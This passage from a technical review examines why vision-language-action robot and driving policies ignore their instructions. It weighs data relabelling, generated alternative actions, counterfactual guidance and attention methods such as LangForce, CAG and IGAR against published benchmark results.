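| Hindsight relabelling | Whatever the robot achieved | Recorded | Recorded | Only if similar scenes already contain different actions |
| Generating alternative actions | New | Generated | Recorded | Yes, if the actions suit the goals |
| Editing images | Recorded or new | Recorded | Edited | Yes, if it puts a second goal and action into a familiar scene |
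| Demonstrating another task in an old layout | New | New | New | Yes |

### Treating the result as the goal

Hindsight relabelling comes from reinforcement learning. If a robot tries to reach one goal and ends up somewhere else, the algorithm replaces the original goal with the state the robot did reach, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching that state. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that this is possible because the requested goal doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. The most common version, Hindsight Experience Replay, assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal. Language fits this assumption poorly, since lifting the kettle could satisfy both "lift the kettle" and "clear the hob".

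The new goal doesn't have to be the final state. *GCHR* (2025) defines the goals available at step t as

{ φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T }

where φ converts a state into a goal and T is the last step. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) relabels expert demonstrations with later states in the same way. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) extends relabelling to tasks other than reaching a state, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a task from behaviour.

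Labelling a recording with many goals doesn't necessarily teach the robot to use the goal when choosing an object. A recording of a robot lifting a kettle could be labelled with the goals "gripper beside the kettle", "gripper on the handle" and "kettle in the air". All three require the same first movement and differ only in when the robot should stop.

Relabelling is more useful when recordings of similar scenes end differently. Suppose that in 100 attempts at the hob, the robot lifts the kettle 80 times and pushes the cup 20 times. The choice between these actions has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and a goal label that describes what happened can remove all of it. CALVIN and Interactive Language suit this approach because people performed many tasks in the same surroundings.

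A robot that already ignores its goal keeps repeating the usual task, so it needs some exploration to produce this variety.

Relabelled attempts can also include detours that a policy shouldn't copy. Zhang and Stadie (2022) found in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, outperformed behavioural cloning on relabelled data. Adding cloning to Q-learning helped only when they cloned just the actions that, by those estimates, brought the agent closer to the goal.

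### Alternative endings for recorded journeys

The researchers behind *CAST* generate new actions as well as new instructions. They started with navigation recordings that had no instructions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to write descriptions of what the robot had done. They then added things it could have done instead:

1. A program divides each recording where the robot turns sharply and gives each segment a short command, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
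2. A small policy learns to follow these commands while avoiding obstacles.
3. At each division, Gemini proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed, together with a matching short command.
4. The small policy turns the command into eight steps of movement, which become an alternative ending to the recording.

Two instructions can now lead to different movements from the same camera image. For example, a recording of a robot turning right into a hallway gets a second ending in which the robot turns left towards a door. The new examples are added where the paths branch, which is where the goal matters.

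If a is the movement, ℓ the full instruction, o the image and c the short command, then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

If four short commands are equally common at a junction and each full instruction implies one of them, the instruction provides at least two bits of information about the movement. If all the instructions are paraphrases that imply the same command, the lower bound is zero.

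The small policy could have the same problem as the larger one, because nobody may have recorded a left turn in a particular corridor. But the method makes the generalisation easier, because "turn left" occurs in many other places and the small policy has to carry it out for only a few steps.

The final dataset contained 86,000 alternative endings. The researchers used it to train a three-billion-parameter VLA, and trained the same network on the hindsight descriptions alone for comparison. They tested both on a real robot, with 45 trials for each type of instruction.

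| Instruction | Successes with alternative endings | Successes with hindsight descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 | 7 |
| Keep moving along or between objects | 27 | 2 |
| Move relative to a landmark | 17 | 14 |

These task-by-task results amount to a gain of 33 percentage points, although *CAST* reports an overall improvement of 27%. *CAST* also reports that the policy trained only on descriptions largely ignored language. This supports distinguishing new labels from new actions, but no comparison policy received the same amount of extra data without the new goals.

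The landmark results are harder to explain. Ten of the 14 successes by the policy trained without alternative endings came from two instructions, to move to the left and to the right of a pillar. The policy trained with alternative endings succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials on the same instructions. If the robot started from the same place each time, a policy that ignored language couldn't have followed both instructions.

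For robot arms, the researchers generated 500,000 alternatives for 60,000 BridgeData V2 recordings. The new movements came from an existing policy that could follow short commands such as "move the corn to the plate". In scenes with distractors, the VLA trained with these alternatives succeeded in 32 of 60 trials, compared with 19 for a VLA trained without them. The 32 is the sum of the individual task results, but the paper prints a total of 35. Without distractors, the scores were 35 with the alternatives and 32 without. The gain was therefore larger in scenes where the robot could have done more than one thing.

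### Several futures for one traffic scene

In a driving simulator, a program can calculate what would have happened if the car had done something else. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) use these calculations in *SimLingo* to train a VLA that drives from camera images. They note that when an instruction is written afterwards to describe what an expert driver did, the image alone may be enough to predict the action. They therefore pair each scene with several instructions and actions, in a task they call action dreaming.

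For each saved moment, a program simulates alternatives such as braking, speeding up, changing lane or driving towards an object. A simple physics model calculates the car's path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program then checks for collisions and labels each action as safe or unsafe. The training data can therefore include examples where the instruction conflicts with what the scene suggests, such as accelerating at a red light, even if they would be dangerous on a real road. A separate input sets whether the model plans every requested movement or refuses unsafe ones.

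Training on this data raised the average success rate from 28.22% to 72.96%, according to the paper's text, though its table gives the starting average as 24.52%. The comparison model had learned only the simulator's standard navigation commands, so its low score could come from the many unfamiliar test instructions as well as from relying on the scene. A model trained on descriptions of the expert's actions would have been a better comparison.

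The comparison model succeeded on 56% of instructions to speed up but only 3% of instructions to change lane. The car may often have been about to accelerate anyway, in which case a model could succeed without using the instruction.

These tests scored the planned movement without carrying it out. A lane change counted as successful if the planned path ended closer to the requested path's endpoint than to the expert's, so a success doesn't show that the car could complete the lane change safely. In separate driving tests, the average score was 85.1 with action dreaming and 84.4 without it, so the extra data did not noticeably harm ordinary driving.

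### A conflicting instruction on the same road

*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested how two other language-guided driving models respond to changes in their instructions. It changed only the text, keeping the route, weather, traffic settings and random seed fixed. Some versions paraphrased the instruction, left out details or added typing errors. Others contradicted it, for example by telling the car to ignore its navigation and turn right instead of left.

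The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine progress along the original route with penalties for traffic violations.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| With errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
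| Contradictory | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

A good driving policy should behave the same way when its instruction is paraphrased, but not necessarily when the instruction contradicts the intended route. Hamid and colleagues count following a contradictory instruction as a weakness because it overrides that route. In a conflict test, though, turning right when told to turn right would show that the car uses its goal input.

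The large drops on short routes suggest that the contradictory text affected where the cars went. But the score doesn't show whether they made the requested turn, since a car could lose points either by obeying the text or by becoming confused. On the full routes, these runs tended to end with the car off its route instead of stuck, which is consistent with obedience but doesn't prove it. LMDrive's score on the full routes also rose by 9.4 points when the instructions contained errors, so its 4.4-point fall with contradictory text is weak evidence that the text had any effect.

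A car can often take several routes at a junction, so these models probably needed instructions during training. To test whether the scene can override the instruction, researchers would need to find junctions where the training car always turned the same way, instruct the model to go a different way, and record which way it goes.

### New demonstrations in old layouts

Hou and Zhao recorded new demonstrations instead of relabelling old LIBERO recordings, although they call their method data augmentation. They wrote controllers that performed 16 new tasks from the original starting states, and collected about 150 demonstrations of each. The new tasks change the object, its destination, the description of which object to take, or the action performed on a drawer. Before using a task, they checked that the robot could grasp the object and reach the destination.

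The table adds two of their π0.5 training runs to the three described earlier. The success rates are for the new tasks used in training.

| New tasks in training | Original tasks in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The fine-tuning data contained only one task, so the instruction was redundant again, and the 90% result isn't evidence that the policy learned to use it. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorisation. In the 16-task run without original tasks, the same problem would arise in any layout that had only one new task.

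The gains didn't extend to the wider benchmark of 59 new tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of trials before the extra training, 22.8% after training with five new tasks and all 40 original ones, and 20.4% after training with 16 new tasks and the same 40. Success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% after training with five new tasks and to 85.5% after training with 16.

Hou and Zhao interpret this as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five training runs with low-rank fine-tuning and small batches. The experiments do show that adding a few goals to old layouts doesn't reliably teach a policy to follow instructions in general.

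Hou and Zhao also found that π0.5 failed all 260 trials in which the instruction changed only the destination, and concluded that it almost completely ignores destinations. But π0.5 followed changes of destination in Li and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Goal, where its training data included several destinations in the same scene. Twelve of Hou and Zhao's 13 destination tasks used LIBERO-Spatial layouts, each of which had only one task in the original training data. The failures may therefore come from the training data rather than a general inability to understand destinations.

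### Wrong labels, impossible actions and edited images

Generated labels can be wrong. Eleven people judged a sample of 440 labels from *CAST* and rated about 60% of the hindsight descriptions and 70% of the alternative instructions as correct. If there were two equally common goals and a wrong label always named the other one, a label with 70% accuracy would carry about 0.12 bits of information instead of 1. The actual errors were probably less damaging. The judges also rejected an alternative if its movement would likely cause a collision, even if the instruction described the direction correctly.

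Checking for collisions removes some impossible actions, but the result depends on the simulation. In Renz and colleagues' data, other cars don't react to the simulated car, so a lane change that another driver would make room for may appear to cause a crash.

Even a correct alternative path may lack the images the robot would see along it. *CAST* provides only the image where the paths branch. When a person walked in front of the robot, its success rate fell from 63% to about 40%, and it often failed to return to its task after avoiding the person. The researchers suggest that slow control or the missing images might be responsible.

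Image models could fill this gap, but their images may not match real ones, and errors can accumulate over a video. The edited images in Xing and colleagues' experiment, for example, were too crude for testing task success.

Editing can also create a new shortcut. Suppose the real hob recordings all show someone lifting the kettle, and all the added examples of lifting the cup have a blurred edge around the cup. The policy can then use the blur to identify the task, which makes the instruction redundant again. Editing the kettle recordings in the same way would remove this clue. As a check, a first-frame classifier should be unable to predict the task from the edited hob images.

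## Can the training objective or the decoding step correct a policy without new data?

Relabelling and editing still have to produce examples in which the goal matters. Other methods leave the recordings unchanged and alter the training loss, or alter how a trained policy turns its predictions into movements. These methods have improved several policies by strengthening the influence that the goal input already has, but they can't supply expert actions for combinations of scene and goal that nobody recorded.

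### Splitting a policy in two

LangForce, a training method from Lian and colleagues, starts from Bayes' rule. With s for the scene, g for the goal and a for the action, the rule splits a policy into three factors:

π(a | s, g) = p(g | a, s) · p(a | s) / p(g | s)

The factor p(a | s) is a vision-only prior, the probability of each action given only the scene. The factor p(g | a, s) is a likelihood, or how well the action explains the instruction. Dividing by p(g | s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

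Suppose people at the hob asked for the kettle 95% of the time and for the cup 5% of the time, and the expert always complied. If someone now asks for the cup, the prior for lifting it is 0.05, the likelihood is 1 and p(g | s) is 0.05. The policy therefore lifts the cup with probability 1 × 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, no matter how much more often the expert lifted the kettle. But if nobody ever asked for the cup, the prior and p(g | s) are both zero and the formula is undefined, which is the identifiability problem again.

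Lian and colleagues argue that when the scene predicts the instruction, the likelihood stops depending on the action and the policy collapses to its prior. In three pilot experiments, they trained a policy without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy with instructions. On LIBERO, it scored 99.6% on the Object suite and 9.8% on Goal, much like Chen and colleagues' goal-blind policy. In the third experiment, they trained the policy on BridgeData V2 and Fractal and tested it on SimplerEnv, a simulator for real-robot tasks, where it almost never succeeded.

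The ordinary policy was probably using its instructions in the SimplerEnv tasks, even though the result there is presented as the key evidence for a vision shortcut. It scored 55.2% with instructions, and it should have failed if it had collapsed to a vision-only policy.

### How LangForce trains the two parts

LangForce tries to increase the log ratio between the full policy and the prior:

log π(a | s, g) − log p(a | s) = log p(g | a, s) − log p(g | s)

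The true average of this ratio over the recordings is I(A; G | S), which is zero when the scene fixes the goal. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers add 64 trainable tokens, called latent action queries, to a vision-language model. Only the model's outputs at these tokens reach the action module. Each token can read only the tokens before it, so the position of the queries determines what they can use.
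2. In one pass, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries see only the image, and the action module learns to predict the expert's action from them. The gradient of this loss stops at the action module, so it doesn't train the vision-language model to rely on the scene.
3. In another pass, the order is image, instruction, queries. This is the ordinary policy, and the only pass that runs after training.
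4. The vision-only pass also gives the probability of the instruction's words, given the image and the queries. The method subtracts the log-probability given the image alone and rewards a larger difference.
5. The total loss is 0.7 × (action loss with the instruction) + 0.3 × (action loss without it) − 0.1 × (log ratio).

The fourth step doesn't clearly implement the theory. The subtracted term is held constant during training, so it contributes no gradient. The remaining term rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the image and from queries with access only to the image, which is close to rewarding the shortcut from scene to goal. As a control, Lian and colleagues trained a network to predict the instruction directly from the image. It scored 56.9% on SimplerEnv, while the full method scored 66.5%, so LangForce does something more than the control that the formula doesn't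 explain.

### What LangForce improved

The gain on SimplerEnv was 11.3 percentage points. According to the ablations, the queries contributed 2.3 points, training with two passes added 3.8, and the log ratio added 5.2. Tripling the weight of the log ratio removed nearly all of its benefit. More than half of the total gain came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket. The comparison scores came from earlier publications. The ordinary policy's four task scores are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests only 24 trials per task. That would give the policy's average score a standard error of nearly 5 points.

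On RoboCasa, LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. The table groups the tasks by type and gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions | LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item away and close the door or drawer | 54.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| Move an item from a cutting board | 45.2 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Move an item from a placemat | 32.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
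| Move an item from a tray | 44.8 | 39.2 | 47.2 |
| Move an item from a plate | 42.0 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

Instructions made the most difference in the plate tasks, where LangForce brought no improvement, perhaps because the ordinary policy already used instructions well there. But LangForce gained 8 points on the tray tasks, where a policy did better without instructions, so some of its benefit probably has little to do with following instructions. With 50 trials per task, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

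Lian and colleagues also measured how well each network could predict the instruction from a LIBERO-Goal image. The average loss was 8.51 nats per token for the ordinary policy and 9.47 for LangForce, and they interpret the higher loss as a sign that LangForce preserves uncertainty about the goal. But a network that knew the ten instructions and guessed among them would have a total loss of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole instruction. Both networks did far worse, so LangForce may have just been worse at predicting the text.

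The real-robot results are stronger evidence of instruction following. LangForce picked and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. When the block's colour was absent from the robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2. However, the demonstrations already required the instruction, because the researchers had recorded all four vegetables in the same scene and had put several block colours on the table at once. The objective may help a policy learn more from such data.

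### Amplifying the instruction's effect

*When Vision Overrides Language* keeps the trained policy fixed and changes its output. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, tests policies on 50 new tasks in LIBERO layouts. Some targets were only background objects in training, others never appeared in training, and some tasks have several steps. For both the requested task and the layout's original task, the benchmark records whether the gripper touches the target object and whether the robot completes the task.

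Its remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), combines two predictions:

guided action = u + ω(c − u)

Here c is the prediction with the instruction, u is a prediction without it, and ω sets the guidance strength. At ω = 1 the result is the ordinary policy's prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. They obtained u either by giving the same policy an empty instruction, which needs no training, or by training a separate vision-action policy on the same recordings.

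The linear model with two cues shows why the choice of u matters. At the hob, it outputs 1.0 for "lift the kettle" and 0.8 for "lift the cup", though the correct output for the cup is −1. It outputs 0.9 when the goal cue is blanked. A separate policy trained only on the scene outputs 1.0.

| ω | Kettle request, blanked goal | Cup request, blanked goal | Kettle request, separate policy | Cup request, separate policy |
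|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

With the blanked goal, the guidance has to be very strong before the model chooses the cup, and at that strength the model badly overshoots on the kettle. A separate policy avoids this problem in the linear model because it predicts the familiar action exactly. If the goal weight were zero, c and u would be equal for every request, and ω would have no effect.

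The results on LIBERO-CF, in percent, broadly fit this picture.

| Policy | Source of u | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| | Empty instruction | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| | Separate policy | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| π0 | No guidance | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| | Empty instruction | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
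| | Separate policy | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| | Empty instruction | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| | Separate policy | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

For π0.5, guidance without training raised the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the requested object by 9.7 percentage points and task success by 3.6. Guidance with a separate policy raised them by 15.5 and 8.5 points over the unguided policy.

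CAG was much better at stopping the original task than at getting the policy to do the requested one. When CAG used a separate policy, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task 37.6 percentage points less often but the requested task only 1.7 points more often. π0.5 still touched the original object in 52.2% of episodes, so guidance often disrupted the original movement without redirecting the arm.

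Guidance in image generators usually relies on one network that learns to work with and without its condition because training randomly drops it. *TAG* (Zhou et al., 2026) describes the same practice in VLAs. After π0.5 was fine-tuned with dropped instructions, the guided policy touched the requested object in only 9.5% of episodes on one LIBERO-CF suite, compared with 39.3% for the original policy without guidance. Dropping instructions probably gave the network more practice in choosing the task from the scene.

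### When there is little to amplify, or the wrong thing

OpenVLA-OFT never completed a requested task on LIBERO-CF's Object suite, with or without guidance. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that the instruction had almost no effect on the policy's behavior in LIBERO-Object scenes.

The real-robot tests of π0.5 show the same limit for particular words. When the instruction named a can of Sprite or Fanta, the guided robot went for the correct can every time. But when the instruction specified the left cup in a row of three identical cups, the robot went for it in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 2 without guidance.

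Guidance may also have a smaller effect to amplify later in a task. In *DeRail* (2026), which studies instructions that change while the robot is moving, a new instruction shifted a policy's visual attention less after 24 steps than at the start. The shift was 46.1% smaller in the main camera's view and 54.6% smaller in the wrist camera's. Attention doesn't directly measure the effect on the action, but π0 and π0.5 also stopped following new instructions during the approach in Li and colleagues' experiment with two bowls.

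Amplifying an instruction can make matters worse if the instruction triggers the wrong behaviour. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where CAG usually sent π0.5 to the soup's old location. Pathway-Separated Guidance addresses this problem, which may not be limited to remembered locations. On LIBERO-Goal, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* found that altered instructions triggered other behaviours from training even when these didn't satisfy the request. Amplifying such an instruction could make the robot more likely to carry out one of those behaviours.

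### Changing where the network looks

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IGAR, a method that changes a policy's attention while it runs. IGAR uses extreme activations to find attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their relevance. It then selects attention heads that attend to the image without being dominated by visual sinks, cuts those heads' attention to sinks by 40%, and gives the freed attention to other tokens.

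The paper's formula takes attention only from sinks within the text and gives it to other text tokens, although the paper describes this as moving attention from the image to the instruction. For example, if a head gives 75% of its attention to the image, 20% to a text sink and 5% to the remaining words, the sink ends up with 12% and the remaining words with 13%, while the image still has 75%. This could make the object's name more influential, but it doesn't directly reduce the image's weight.

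The test, ICBench, uses impossible instructions, such as asking for a white bowl when the only bowls are black. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 completed the original task 97.4% of the time with the normal instruction and 96.2% with the wrong colour. ICBench scores a policy by how far its success falls, so a policy that is confused by any unusual word would also score well. The paper reports that, in simulation, IGAR substantially reduced how often policies completed the original task despite an impossible instruction, and that it preserved normal performance. It also interrupted a real arm given contradictory instructions. Because the instructions don't describe a valid alternative task, these tests can't show whether IGAR helps a robot switch to one.

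Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedVLA*, instead train extra attention heads in π0's action module. Some heads learn to look at the object or destination that matters at each stage, using the loss

−log(share of attention on the labelled region)

Others learn to recognise the current skill or read features from a depth network. A vision-language model and a segmentation model produce most of the labels, and people check them. Annotating 50 episodes takes about 4 minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand.

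With the heads, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68.2% to 75.4%, and from 69.6% to 79.9% when the layout changed. But with reworded instructions it barely changed, going from 63.1% to 62.6%. The heads helped the policy attend to its target but not interpret instructions. If every hob recording labels the kettle as the target, a head can learn to find the kettle without using the instruction.

### New information or a new weighting?

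Only GuidedVLA adds labels to the recordings. The results below on familiar tasks come from different tests, so they show whether each method hurt performance but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it adds to the recordings | Success on familiar tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Nothing | 96.5% and 98.4% on LIBERO |
| CAG with a separate policy | Nothing, but it runs two policies at each step | 62 and 66 of 80 real-robot trials |
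| IGAR | Nothing | Little change, according to the paper |
| GuidedVLA | Object regions, skill labels and depth features | 55.8% and 75.8% on two real robots |

The counts for CAG sum the trials for the most practised task in each of eight scenes. On the 16 less familiar instructions, successes rose from 61 to 92 out of 160 trials. The CAG paper doesn't report the method's effect on the original LIBERO tasks. Increasing the guidance strength eventually reduced success on the new tasks.

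A method that adds no new data can still help a policy use what it learned elsewhere. In one real-robot scene, π0.5 had no demonstrations with a Rubik's Cube or a basketball, yet CAG raised its success with them from 11 to 15 of 20 trials. There may be less prior learning to use after narrow fine-tuning, which, according to *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), weakens a model's ability to connect words with objects.

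When the instruction is completely redundant with the scene, Li and colleagues' proof also applies to LangForce, so a policy that ignores its instruction can get the same LangForce loss as one that follows it. The loss could still make the instruction-following policy easier to learn, as Yin and colleagues' penalty on stored information did in meta-learning. Lian and colleagues didn't test for this by training a policy on scenes with one task each and then asking it for a different task in those scenes.
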